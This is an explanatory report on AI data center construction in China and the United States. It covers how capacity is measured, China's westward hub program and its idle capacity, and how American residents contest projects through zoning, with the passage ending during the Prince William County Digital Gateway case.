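# AI data centers in China and the United States: China's building boom and America's local resistance

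## The CBS report, and how to measure a data center

An AI data center is a building or campus of servers with specialized chips for training and running artificial intelligence models. The United States and China lead the world in building them. American residents have fought projects over permits, power bills and water, and in 2026 the disputes reached state governments and the ballot. China's government has steered computing toward the country's windy, sparsely populated north and west, where visiting reporters have described a construction boom and little sign of public opposition.

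On 12 November 2026, CBS News published *While many Americans resist, China embraces AI data center boom* (2026) by Anna Coren, a correspondent based in Hong Kong. She reported from Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people in Inner Mongolia, about four hours' drive northwest of Beijing. According to the story's summary, Chinese AI firms have "smooth sailing" while American technology companies face opposition, and the Chinese firms are racing to catch up and hope to overtake them. In a companion video, Inner Mongolian farmers talk to CBS News about the data centers.

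Other broadcasters had been to Ulanqab in the weeks before. CNN published a report from the city on 13 October, and China Money Network (2026), which summarized it, likewise described public opposition as absent in China. The Singapore broadcaster CNA followed on 8 November with *China's 'potato capital' cultivates new crop of data centres* (2026), which covers the same boom with more concern. It reports that data centers are replacing potato farms and that there are doubts about water because the region is prone to drought. Residents may therefore have grounds for complaint even if there is no protest for a visitor to film.

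Coren's summary makes one claim about opposition and another that Chinese firms are behind but gaining. The second claim is about quantity, and whether it holds depends heavily on what one counts.

### What the buildings contain

Data centers of every kind hold much the same equipment. In *Energy demand from AI*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply and demand, lists servers, storage systems, networking equipment, cooling, and two kinds of backup power. According to IEA figures in Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, servers use about 60% of a data center's electricity, storage and networking about 5% each, and cooling 7% to 30%, depending on how efficient the site is.

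A traditional data center uses 10 to 25 megawatts (MW), according to the IEA, while a large AI center can exceed 100 MW. The power density of AI servers rose elevenfold between 2020 and 2025. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* forecasts that by 2027 a single server rack, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

Nearly all of that power ends up as heat. Ostrovsky (2026) explains in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, a guide for the research group Epoch AI, that in a modern AI center a liquid coolant runs through metal plates, absorbs heat from the servers and passes it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Less than half the electricity reaches the AI chips. The conversion factors in Epoch AI's *Methodology* imply that for every 100 watts the AI chips use, ordinary processors, memory, networking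 and other computing equipment bring the total to about 174 watts, and cooling and other overheads raise it to roughly 209 to 244.

The cooling machinery is so bulky that it usually stands on the roof or around the building, where it is visible in satellite pictures. To identify an AI data center, Epoch AI's researchers look for rectangular units topped with fans, a row of diesel generators, and an electrical substation. The method can also distinguish AI computing from ordinary computing on the same campus. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), two of the three building zones at Huawei's site near Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, have enough cooling for AI, and the third does not.

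The power has to be steady as well as plentiful. In an outage, an uninterruptible power supply, typically a bank of batteries, keeps the servers running until the generators take over. Operators rarely use either, but they need both because they promise customers very high reliability. Idle chips are also expensive, since servers and networking make up about two thirds of an AI data center's cost. A wind or solar plant cannot supply such a load alone, because its output varies with the weather and, as Ostrovsky points out, today's battery systems run down after a few hours. A data center in a windy region therefore still needs a grid connection, a lot of storage, or some other plant to fill the gaps.

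### Training, inference and distance

Training creates a model. Chips process an enormous amount of data while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Ostrovsky says a recent training run for a leading language model took around 10^26 calculations, spread over hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers also use many times as much computing on experiments and abandoned models as on the final run.

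Inference means running a finished model to answer users. One reply takes roughly 10^14 calculations, so a final training run uses as much computation as about a trillion replies. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026, and a thousand replies to each of them would match that total. Inference can therefore become a very large load even though each reply takes little computation, and AI agents increase it further because they read and write far more than a chatbot does.

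The difference affects where the buildings can go. Latency, the delay between a request and its answer, grows with distance from the user. Light in a glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a thousandth of a second, so a server 1,000 kilometers away adds about a hundredth of a second to the round trip, plus any delay from switches along the route. Someone who waits several seconds for a chatbot to write a paragraph will not notice. The delay would matter for stock trading, and it might matter for controlling a machine remotely. It doesn't matter for training, because no user is waiting for an answer.

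Developers can therefore put training, and a good part of inference, wherever they find land and electricity. VNET, a Chinese data center operator, has said that its Ulanqab campus is oriented toward large language models and handles training-related requests, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026). Distance still has drawbacks. China's planners placed their national computing hubs to handle different types of request, and the western hubs struggle to match the connections of the big cities, according to China Money Network's *China’s Shift to Western AI Data Centers Signals Tech Boom* (2026). In the United States, Epoch AI finds many new sites clustered near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the Midwest and South. In both countries, then, people who live beside an AI data center may be far from most of its users.

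### Units of size

Counting sites is an easy but uninformative way to compare two countries' data centers, because it ignores their size. On 24 August 2026, at a city council meeting in the American town of Linn Valley, one resident argued that the United States had to embrace AI or fall behind China. Another answered that the country already had more than 5,000 data centers to China's 449. The town later checked these figures in its *U.S. vs. China* (2026) and found them accurate. The directory Cloudscene lists 5,427 American sites and 449 Chinese ones, a ratio of 12 to 1. But the directory gives a small local facility and a giant campus one entry each. A count of sites would treat Huawei's site near Hohhot as equal to Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, although Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that the Huawei site has about 7% of the computing capacity.

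Most of the industry measures a data center's size by its power. IT capacity is the power available to the computing equipment alone, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, or 1,000 MW). By this measure, the American lead shrinks to less than 2 to 1. The United States has 39% of the world total and China has 22%, according to S&P Global. Those shares cover data centers of all kinds, including those for ordinary cloud computing as well as AI.

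Megawatt figures for data centers are commonly confused in two ways. The first is to mix up IT capacity with the power a site draws from the grid, which is higher because of cooling and other overheads. When Epoch AI lacks better data, it estimates total power by multiplying IT capacity by 1.2 for hyperscalers, the few companies such as Google and Amazon that run the largest computing operations, and by 1.4 for everyone else. A center with 100 MW of IT capacity may therefore need 120 or 140 MW, and a news story that gives "100 MW" could mean IT capacity or total power. The second is to mix up what runs today with what a company plans. BNEF analysts call computing equipment in active use "live IT capacity", and they expect China's to more than double in five years, according to The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026).

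Companies do not always publish these numbers, so outsiders estimate them. Epoch AI's researchers count cooling units and fans in satellite images, work out how much heat the equipment can remove, and infer the IT capacity from that. They estimate that their figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true one 80% of the time. American sites are often easier to check because builders must file for permits. The permit process gives opponents a chance to object, and it also produces documents that many local governments put online. *Google Omaha* (2026), Epoch AI's profile of a Google data center in Nebraska, draws on a draft air permit with details of the cooling towers. For VNET's campus in Ulanqab, the researchers relied mainly on satellite images.

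The energy a data center uses is its power multiplied by the time it runs. A constant load of 100 MW uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), over the 8,760 hours in a year. An average American household uses about 29 kWh a day, so that is enough for about 83,000 homes. Epoch AI puts average use at 60% to 80% of capacity, so a real 100 MW site would use between 526 and 701 million kWh a year.

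Energy use can also be converted into average power. Caixin Global (2026) reports that internet data services in Ulanqab used 4 billion kWh in the first half of 2026. Over 181 days, that is an average draw of about 920 MW, including cooling. For scale, Enlit World reports that the IEA projects annual electricity use by the world's data centers will rise from 485 billion kWh to 950 billion by 2030. Energy is the right measure for questions about power plants and electricity bills, but it is a poor guide to computing output, since an old chip and a new one can use the same amount of electricity and do very different amounts of work.

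Chinese officials usually measure computing capacity in petaflops (a quadrillion calculations per second) or exaflops (1,000 petaflops). Inner Mongolia had reached 363,000 petaflops by August 2026, according to People's Daily Online's *Inside China's "unlikely" AI computing hub* (2026). A vice minister said the whole country had 1,882 exaflops of "intelligent computing" at the end of March, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026).

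Calculations vary in precision. Scientific simulations need long, exact numbers, while AI models can use short, rough ones, which chips process much faster. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a South China Morning Post story, explains that the Chinese figures count the simpler calculations, so they are far higher than those in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. A Chinese AI total therefore can't be compared directly with an American supercomputer's Top500 score.

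To get around this, Epoch AI converts everything into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform up to 1,979 trillion calculations per second on short, 8-bit numbers. Dividing a site's peak 8-bit speed by that figure gives the number of H100s that would match it. The conversion can also reveal an ambiguity in official totals. If Inner Mongolia's 363,000 petaflops are 8-bit calculations, they equal about 183,000 H100s. If they are 16-bit calculations, which an H100 performs at half the speed, they equal about 367,000. Epoch AI's estimates for just two campuses in the region add up to 204,000, so the 16-bit reading looks more likely, if those estimates are about right.

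Those two campuses and Google's in Omaha show how far power and computing can part ways. All the figures are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Campus | IT capacity now | H100-equivalents now | Capital cost now | Projected IT capacity | Projected H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET, Ulanqab | 221 MW | 123,000 | $8.4 billion | 700 MW (third quarter of 2027) | 388,000 |
| Huawei, near Hohhot | 170 MW | 81,000 | $6.4 billion | 351 MW (first quarter of 2028) | 141,000 |
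| Google, Omaha | 237 MW | 199,000 | $9.0 billion | 395 MW (third quarter of 2028) | 904,000 |

Today the Omaha site has 7% more power than VNET's but 62% more computing, because Google's own chips do more work per watt than the Huawei chips that Epoch AI believes VNET's campus contains. VNET's campus is projected to have far more power than Google's but less than half its computing, so the Chinese site would rank first by megawatts and the American one by H100-equivalents.

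This unit also has weaknesses. Epoch AI often has to infer which chips are inside a building, and a wrong guess would distort the total. The figure is also a theoretical peak, so it doesn't measure how busy the chips are or how well they work together. ChinaTalk uses the same unit in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* but cautions against relying on raw speed alone.

Money is the least reliable measure. Epoch AI calculates the costs in the table at a flat $38 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity, in any country and with any chips, so they only restate the megawatt column in dollars and cannot show whether Chinese builders pay less. Announced sums can include projects that are years from completion or will never be finished. The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, for example, reports the value of 12 agreements at a signing conference. Linn Valley also cites Stanford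 University's figures for private AI investment in 2025: about $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, or 23 to 1. Those sums cover AI businesses in general, not only data centers, and Stanford cautions that they miss some of China's government-backed funding, which is a serious omission because the state directs so much of the building there.

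## China moves its computing west, 2013 to 2025

Companies were building data centers in China's interior for years before the central government had a national policy on them. In 2013 China Telecom, a state-owned telephone company, was working on a data center park in the southwestern province of Guizhou, according to *东数西算加快云网与数据融合 天翼云架起云间高速* (2022), an article from its cloud business, Tianyi Cloud. By 2022 Guiyang, the provincial capital, and the neighboring Gui'an New Area had 23 data centers in operation or under construction. Lin credits the cool climate and official encouragement in *开启数字经济新版图,贵州打造“东数西算”数据底座*, a news feature on the province.

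Ulanqab developed later. Alibaba Cloud opened its first project there in 2020, according to Caixin Global. By February 2022 Huawei also had a site in the city, paired with a larger one in Gui'an. China Electronics News (2022) reported that people in the industry called the two "Gui in the south, Wu in the north".

These companies had already worked out which computing jobs could run far from users. By 2020 China Telecom had chosen its parks in Inner Mongolia and Guizhou for backup storage and offline analysis. It had chosen four crowded regions for video and online shopping, because customers notice delays in those services. The government's 2022 plan divided the work in nearly the same way.

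Operators also had a reason to leave the east. TechCentral, a South African technology news site, reported in 2022 that local governments there limited electricity use and that data centers found it hard to expand. About 80% of China's computing was in the east that year, while 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, a critical article by Irene and Nick for ChinaTalk.

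### Eight hubs and a division of labor

The program's name, Eastern Data, Western Computing, first appeared in 2020 in research from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study for an Estonian think tank, traces the program from that research to a pilot in the western city of Lanzhou that September. In May 2021 the NDRC and three other central bodies issued a plan for national computing hubs. Its nine tasks included faster links between data centers, a secure energy supply and closer monitoring of energy use, according to a summary by Liu (2021), a researcher at Mizuho. On 17 February 2022 the same four bodies approved construction of eight hubs containing ten data center clusters.

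Officials presented the program as the successor to three engineering projects of the early 2000s, which carried water north and sent electricity and gas east. China Daily quoted Sun Wei at the launch as saying that China should plan computing for the whole country at once, as it had with water and power.

| Hub | Clusters | Work the planners assigned in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing–Tianjin–Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Tasks that need a fast network |
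| Yangtze River Delta | Yangtze River Delta, Wuhu | Tasks that need a fast network |
| Guangdong–Hong Kong–Macao | Shaoguan | Tasks that need a fast network |
| Chengdu–Chongqing | Tianfu, Chongqing | Tasks that need a fast network |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger | Storage, backup, offline analysis |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | Storage, backup, offline analysis |
| Gansu | Qingyang | Storage, backup, offline analysis |
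| Ningxia | Zhongwei | Storage, backup, offline analysis |

The four hubs near big cities were to handle tasks such as telemedicine and the control of factory machines, according to China Daily (2022). Even there, planners wanted data centers to move gradually out of the city centers. Shaoguan, north of Guangzhou, is meant to supplement the data centers of the Pearl River Delta, for example, according to Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers*. Irene and Nick point out that only four of the eight hubs are remote, and suggest that a more honest slogan would promise computing 45 minutes outside the city.

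The western hubs suit jobs like film rendering, which takes an enormous amount of computation but doesn't have to be done in real time. A center in Gui'an supplied the computing for more than 40% of the effects shots in the animated hit *Ne Zha 2*, according to Qi's 2025 article on data centers and green power, *推动算力电力协同 提升数据中心绿电使用比例*.

AI training has the same advantage, but the work that officials listed for the west in February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT appeared, was background processing and storage. Training was added later, after planners had laid out the network for other purposes.

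### What a hub gets and what it owes

Regions designated as hubs receive investment and preferential access to digital infrastructure, according to The Star. In return, they take on targets. Each hub set up a group to direct construction. Senior provincial officials lead these groups in several provinces, including Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia.

Beijing also steered projects toward the hubs. In its July 2024 action plan for greener data centers, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the government told builders to give the hub clusters priority for large new sites. It wanted at least 60% of the country's new computing capacity to go to the hub regions by the end of 2025.

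The target for utilization was also 60%. The Chinese government's glossary of official terms, *名词解释*, defines the rate as server racks in use divided by all racks, so a hall with 1,000 racks meets the target when 600 are in use, even if the chips inside are mostly idle. The 2024 plan added a penalty for cities that had data centers more than a year old and were using fewer than half of their racks. In principle, these cities were not to plan new clusters or large projects.

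Officials measure energy efficiency by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which Carbon Brief's *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* defines as all the energy a data center uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, every 100 watts of computing comes with 20 watts of cooling and other overheads. The national average was 1.48 at the end of the government's 2021–2023 action plan. The 2022 requirements were below 1.25 for eastern hubs and below 1.2 for western ones.

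Builders need to meet the PUE targets to get approval and operating licenses in key regions, according to the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators. Cold air makes a low PUE easier to reach, so the targets gave companies a reason to consider building farther north.

The last requirement is that new data centers in the hubs get more than 80% of their annual electricity from renewable sources. A company can connect directly to a wind or solar plant, or buy certificates for renewable power that someone else generated. Because the requirement applies to the year's total, a site with enough certificates could still run on coal power through a windless night. Hanso adds that officials in China, which gets 61% of its power from coal, have trouble checking whether a data center's electricity is clean.

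Planners hoped this rule would also reduce curtailment, the waste of wind and solar power that the grid cannot take. Simeng Deng, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, told AFP that data centers can absorb some of the surplus (*China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI*, The Star, 2026).

### Why local governments competed

The NDRC told poorer provinces that data flowing west would bring money, skilled people and industries. Provinces could offer their own incentives, and data center projects meant immediate spending on land and equipment.

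Officials in Qingyang, a city on the dry plateau of eastern Gansu, responded quickly. In *释放发展潜能 “东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, a report for the China Securities Journal, Yang and He (2022) found that work on seven projects had begun there in the first half of 2022, at a total cost of 1.98 billion yuan. The city was laying out a computing park of more than 11 square kilometers and planned to add 150,000 racks of 2.5 kilowatts each by the end of 2023, a total of 375 MW.

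In the same report, Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, said that filling empty racks in central and western China had been one of the starting points of the program. The west therefore had vacant data centers before the boom began. Wang also proposed that eastern and western cities share the resulting GDP and tax revenue, which suggests that a city could host the machines and still receive little of the income.

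Local ambitions kept growing. All of Ningxia had 31 exaflops of computing at the end of 2024, and the target for its Zhongwei cluster alone was 800 by 2027, almost 26 times as much. Hanso doubted that the target was feasible but found government documents that support the figure.

### The rush after ChatGPT

After ChatGPT showed what large models could do, local governments wanted "intelligent computing centers", the official term for data centers filled with AI chips. In October 2023 the Chinese government (2023) set a national goal of more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, 35% of it for AI. A Reuters review of government procurement documents, carried by Malay Mail (2025), found that state investment in computing centers rose from about 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024.

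Private investors joined in, and some had no background in computing. Hanso cites an MIT Technology Review report that struggling property investors put their capital into data centers, while local officials manipulated the system to get subsidies. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments expected the state and state-owned companies to be the buyers, so they tended to build without considering real demand.

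It is hard to say how many centers they built, because each count covers something different. *Tech war* (Pan, 2024), a South China Morning Post story, gives a consultancy's figure of more than 250 finished or under construction by June 2024. Science and Technology Daily, a state-run newspaper cited by Irene and Nick, counted nearly 150 AI computing projects in operation late that year and nearly 400 more in construction or planning. In April 2025, Trivium China's *NDRC probes AI data center boom amid inefficiency concerns* (2025) reported over 200 AI data centers backed by local governments, most of them small. An official's figure of at least 7,000 licensed computing centers must include a great many unrelated to AI.

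Complaints began early. In late 2023 AI Technology Review, a Chinese publication, was already describing idle servers and the closure of some centers, according to Data Center Knowledge's *China’s Hectic AI Rollout Has Left Data Centers Idling*. By 2025 estimates of the idle share were circulating widely, including one in a commentary in Asia Times that as much as 80% of the new computing capacity stood unused. The main figures are these:

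| Figure | What it covers | Basis | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% in use | Computing centers across China | Estimates from four unnamed sources, with no method given | Malay Mail |
| 34–41% of racks in use | The Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters | A Beijing industry association, May 2025 | Hanso |
| Under 50% of racks filled, and under 30% use of the installed servers | One center in an unnamed western city | Science and Technology Daily | Irene and Nick |
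| Up to 80% idle | New computing capacity from the building drive | "Reportedly", with no method given | Asia Times |

The Asia Times figure may not be independent evidence, since 80% idle means 20% in use, which is the low end of the Reuters range. The rack figures are more reliable because racks can be counted, but they don't show how busy the equipment is. In the center that Science and Technology Daily described, less than half the space held equipment, and that equipment was busy less than 30% of the time. This implies that the site did less than 15% of the work it was designed for, while costing more than 30 million yuan a year to run. This one bad case is weak evidence about the average. The three clusters matter more because they are all national hub sites and all fell far short of the 60% target.

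China did much better on its capacity target. It had 130 exaflops at the program's launch, according to Huanqiu, and 268 by September 2024. (This series measures calculations at higher precision than the 1,882-exaflop AI total, so the two are not comparable.) Officials had much more control over how much computing was built than over whether anyone would use it.

### Why the machines stood idle

Most customers were in the east, far from the western data centers, and reaching them cost more than planners had assumed. A private line of one gigabit per second cost about 160,000 yuan a month, and for some tasks the line made up 75% of the total bill. Such a line carries 324 terabytes in 30 days at full speed, so sending a petabyte would take about three months.

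The routes were also indirect. In 2022 Yang and He described Qingyang as having a direct link to the national internet node in Xi'an. Three years later, according to the Beijing association, data from Qingyang still went west to Lanzhou and then back southeast to Xi'an. Perhaps the direct link served only some carriers or some traffic. Either way, the detour added delay for customers in Shanghai. Planners had wanted delays of no more than 20 milliseconds by 2025, but the project manager who spoke to Reuters said that many remote centers had not met that target.

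Many western data centers ended up storing files, and analysts began to call the program "Eastern Data, Western Storage". Storage was always part of the plan for the west, so this was not quite a failure by the program's 2022 goals, but storage could not justify halls of expensive AI chips.

Skilled staff were scarce too. A 2021 industry report found that 87.5% of China's data center workforce was in the north, east and south of the country. Remote sites had to attract electricians, cooling specialists and network engineers from those regions, or train their own. Chinese media found that some operators lacked the skills for complex AI work, according to Data Center Knowledge.

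Hardware was also a problem. US export limits kept the best chips out of reach, and builders bought a mix of Nvidia chips and Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend. Software written for one kind often runs poorly on another. Some hubs had mainly ordinary processors, which are of little use for large AI models. Many western centers had been equipped for training, but after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the industry shifted its attention from training to inference.

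Some local governments abandoned data center projects. Reuters found 11 cancelled projects in 2023 and more than 100 in the 18 months to July 2025. China was thus also losing many projects in the years when American towns began to fight them, but in the cases Reuters describes, the reason was officials' concern about returns on the investment.

### Linking, moving and approving

In 2025, President Xi Jinping warned against over-investment in AI, and the NDRC started a nationwide review of data centers. It scrutinized projects planned after 20 March more closely and barred local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the review told Reuters that a new project would need an agreement with a buyer for its computing power and a minimum rate of use. Zhongwei also began to reward builders only after they had found clients and installed the equipment.

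Officials proposed to pool and sell the spare capacity of existing data centers. Gong (2025), in *China unveils plan for unified computing power network*, reported for the state broadcaster CGTN that the industry ministry released a plan on 30 May 2025 to connect computing across the country. The plan, *算力互联互通行动计划*, calls for common standards by 2026 and a basic nationwide connection of public computing by 2028. The ministry was also working with the three state telephone companies on a platform to sell the pooled capacity. A customer would state how much computing and network capacity it needed, and the system would find a data center with room.

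Pooling might help with jobs that can wait, such as rendering or a small training run. It is less promising for training the largest models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. Industry sources told Reuters that the technology for moving computing power to users in real time was still underdeveloped. The mixture of chips also makes a single service harder to build, but Chen Yili, an engineer at a think tank under the ministry, told a conference that users would not have to worry about which chips did the work. Even if Chen is right, a better network would not create demand for unwanted chips.

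Planners also turned to sites nearer the big cities. A March 2025 plan assigned training to the existing remote centers and inference to new ones close to users, according to a summary of press coverage on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The best-known example is Wuhu, a Yangtze city within reach of Shanghai, Hangzhou and Nanjing. Huawei and the three state telephone companies are building data centers there on a 760-acre island of former rice fields, according to TechRadar's *China's Project Stargate rival is pushing new data centers across the country*. Tech Edition's *China builds rival to US Project Stargate* puts the investment at $37 billion, compared with an estimated $500 billion for Stargate, the American program of OpenAI and its partners.

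Wuhu was one of the ten clusters that the government approved in February 2022, so officials were shifting emphasis within the original plan, although commentators have presented Wuhu as a remedy for mistakes made in the west. The shift still matters to people nearby, because the data center in Wuhu takes up farmland in one of the most crowded parts of the country, while one on the Inner Mongolian grassland may have few neighbors.

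The strictest measure requires large projects to get national approval before construction can begin, according to BNEF analysts cited in The Star's September 2026 report. Beijing had already shut local governments out of small projects, so it now restricts both small and large ones. More rules may follow, as Trivium China's *MIIT rumored to rein in local data center builds* (2026) relayed unconfirmed reports in July 2026 of new guidance on the types of data center that local governments may build.

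Local enthusiasm has continued despite all this. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026), a South China Morning Post article, described a nationwide scramble in which towns and counties were winning investment from major cities. Authorities in Dongguan, in the south, had just announced a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island off the small town of Shatian. Some experts again worried about overbuilding.

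### Was the money wasted?

Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, told Reuters that building data centers in remote western provinces had lacked an economic justification from the start. Irene and Nick reach much the same view by looking at costs. Cheap western power matters less once the building and chips are counted along with operating costs. The NDRC had argued that electricity can make up 70% of a data center's operating costs, but a ChinaTalk estimate for a 400 MW AI data center puts it at only about 5% of total costs over three years.

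Caixin Global reports that low power prices in Ulanqab can save a 1 GW data center 5 billion yuan (about $740 million) a year. That is roughly 2% of the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for building a gigawatt of IT capacity. A company could easily lose more than it saves on power by leaving its chips idle. Poorer provinces, including Guizhou, also borrowed heavily to take part.

The better argument for the program is that operators may not be able to get enough power in the east. Eastern cities ration electricity, and an operator that has reached its limit there can't get more by paying a little extra. In parts of China, a grid connection takes longer to build than the data center it serves. Rui Ma, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, toured the country's AI industry in 2025 and told Fortune (2025) that people there regarded power for data centers as a "solved problem".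 Ma, who said she is not an energy expert, was reporting her impression from meetings with insiders.

Later demand is stronger evidence. Alibaba's data centers in Ulanqab ran out of capacity after demand jumped in late 2023, while other western centers stood half empty. In May 2026 an official in Hami, in the far-western region of Xinjiang, told China Daily (2026) that three clients were competing for one company's computing power. Both accounts come from people with an interest in promoting the data centers. BNEF's figures, which are less open to that objection, show more than half of China's planned data center capacity in the north and northwest.

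Eastern provinces still lead in existing computing, according to a 2025 ranking cited by Irene and Nick. Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu take the first three places, ahead of Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. The ranking and BNEF's figure can both be true, because BNEF's figure covers what companies intend to build. BNEF also says that the north and northwest have a much smaller operating fleet.

The planners' role in creating the new demand is harder to determine. Alibaba had chosen Ulanqab two years before the program began and might well have expanded there without it. Hub status probably helped with network links and official support, but none of these accounts separates its effect from that of cheap land and power.

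Land, buildings and grid connections can sit unused for several years and still be useful, but AI chips lose their value quickly whether or not anyone uses them. The local governments that filled small halls with mismatched chips have probably lost most of the money they spent on that hardware. Those halls are also of little use to DeepSeek and Z.AI, which are now building sites of a gigawatt or more in and around Inner Mongolia. The land and power in the hub regions are more useful to such companies. BNEF expects the north and northwest to become China's largest source of computing capacity by 2028.

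## How American communities learned to stop data centers, 2023 to 2025

A large data center in China needs national approval. In the United States, the decision usually belongs to a county board or town council, whose members answer to the people who live near the site. State and federal agencies issue some permits, but developers can often design a project to avoid needing them, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Getting It Right* (2026), a guide for residents and local officials. The center, a nonprofit that campaigns on data centers, adds that the zoning decision usually comes first, before a project gains momentum. Residents who want to stop a data center therefore concentrate on zoning.

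The rules differ from state to state, and the steps below are Virginia's. Northern Virginia is the largest data center market in the world, with 13% of reported capacity, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission.

### The steps a project goes through

A developer often starts with an option, a contract that gives it the right to buy the land at an agreed price if the county approves the project. The landowner can refuse to sign, but neighbors have no say at this stage. They may not know who the buyer is, because large companies often buy land and file applications through subsidiaries or shell companies.

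The county's zoning code then determines whether anyone votes on the project. If the code allows data centers on that land "by right", planning staff check the plans against written standards, there is no public hearing, and elected officials can't refuse. Some data centers went up beside homes this way. JLARC found that until 2021 Fairfax County classed data centers as telecommunications facilities and allowed them in areas zoned for homes and offices.

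If the zoning code requires a special permit, elected officials can refuse it or impose conditions, such as a cap on water use, without the developer's consent. If the code doesn't allow data centers on the land at all, the developer has to ask for a rezoning. Officials can refuse that too, but they can attach only conditions that the developer voluntarily offers, known in Virginia as proffers.

Special permits and rezonings normally require public hearings. The county's planning commission makes a recommendation, and the elected board then holds its own hearing and votes. Opponents who lose can sue if they own or occupy property close to the site and face a harm that the general public doesn't share. They have 30 days to challenge a faulty public notice. Developers can also sue. *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (Key, 2026) reported on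 4 December that two companies had sued the county for rejecting their applications.

The state issues environmental permits. A site needs an air permit if it could emit more than 40 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and data centers usually need one because they have so many diesel generators (54 per site on average). The permit limits how long the generators can run. A company that wants to take more than 10,000 gallons a day from a non-tidal river needs a water permit, but most data centers buy their water from a local utility that already has one. Only two data centers in Virginia had their own water permits when JLARC studied them. State permits can limit what a data center does once it is running, but they seem to give opponents few chances to stop one from being built.

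The grid connection gives opponents more chances to delay a project. The electric utility can delay connecting a large customer if the transmission lines can't carry the load, although JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found it less clear whether a shortage of power plants is also a valid reason. New substations and lines can require approval from the State Corporation Commission, which regulates utilities, and that means more hearings. In the Bren Mar district of Fairfax County, residents fought a data center called Plaza 500. After the county board gave it initial approval in September 2024, they began fighting the substation and power lines it needed, according to *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from Data Center Watch, a tracker run by the firm 10a Labs.

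Virginia has since required some of this information earlier in the approval process. Before a county can approve a rezoning or special permit for a new data center of 100 MW or more, the Code of Virginia's *Siting of data centers; site assessment* (2026) requires the utility to tell the county which substations will serve the site. The developer must also study how noise from the data center would affect homes and schools within 500 feet.

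The last step is tax. Virginia has exempted data center equipment from sales tax since 2010, which saved the industry $928 million in the 2023 fiscal year, and counties can also offer lower local rates. The legislature can end the exemption, and a new county board can try to reopen a local deal. In King George County, for example, Amazon reached an agreement in December 2023 for a $6 billion project. Within months, a newly elected board voted to renegotiate it, and in April 2024 voted to reconsider the zoning of more than 500 acres of Amazon's land.

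### The Prince William Digital Gateway

The most important American case was the Digital Gateway project in Prince William County, Virginia, about 35 miles from Washington. It began in late 2020, when landowners along Pageland Lane approached county board members about selling to data center developers, according to All Virginia News' *Failed Digital Gateway data center project changed Northern Virginia’s future* (2026). Ann Wheeler, who chaired the board, wanted the county to depend less on taxes from homes. In November 2022 the board amended the county's long-term plan to allow data centers there, and two developers, QTS and Compass, applied for three rezonings.

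According to Judge Stuart Raphael's appeals court opinion in *Board of County Supervisors of Prince William County, Virginia v. Oak Valley* (Raphael 2026), the rezonings covered 1,760 acres of mostly rural land and allowed up to 37 data centers with about 22 million square feet of floor space. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, which opposed the project, said it would have needed an estimated 3 to 6 GW. Even the lower figure is about three times what VNET's Ulanqab campus would draw at its full projected size, including cooling.

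The site bordered Manassas National Battlefield Park, and the head of the American Battlefield Trust said that some of the buildings would have stood on core battlefield land. Neighbors also objected. Cameron Rohrer, whose property is 130 feet from the site, worried about noise in a house where six children are homeschooled. Jeffrey Jensen feared for a drinking-water well and 25 beehives, and Michael Donegan expected to live beside a construction site for 10 to 15 years.

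The developers offered to limit noise at the edge of residential land to 60 decibels by day and 55 at night, except during construction and power outages. These limits would still have allowed much of the noise that residents elsewhere were complaining about. JLARC reviewed measurements at data centers that had drawn complaints and found levels of 40 to 59 decibels, which bother people because the noise never stops. Neighbors also expected their homes to lose value, but JLARC had found no evidence of this in Virginia by 2024, possibly because housing in the north of the state was so scarce.

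The county's planning staff and planning commission recommended denial. The board's hearing began on 12 December 2023 and lasted 27 hours, including more than 17 hours of public comment. During the night the developers submitted revised proffers, which the staff said they had not been able to vet thoroughly. A motion to deny the rezonings failed 4–4, and the board then approved them 4–3, with one abstention.

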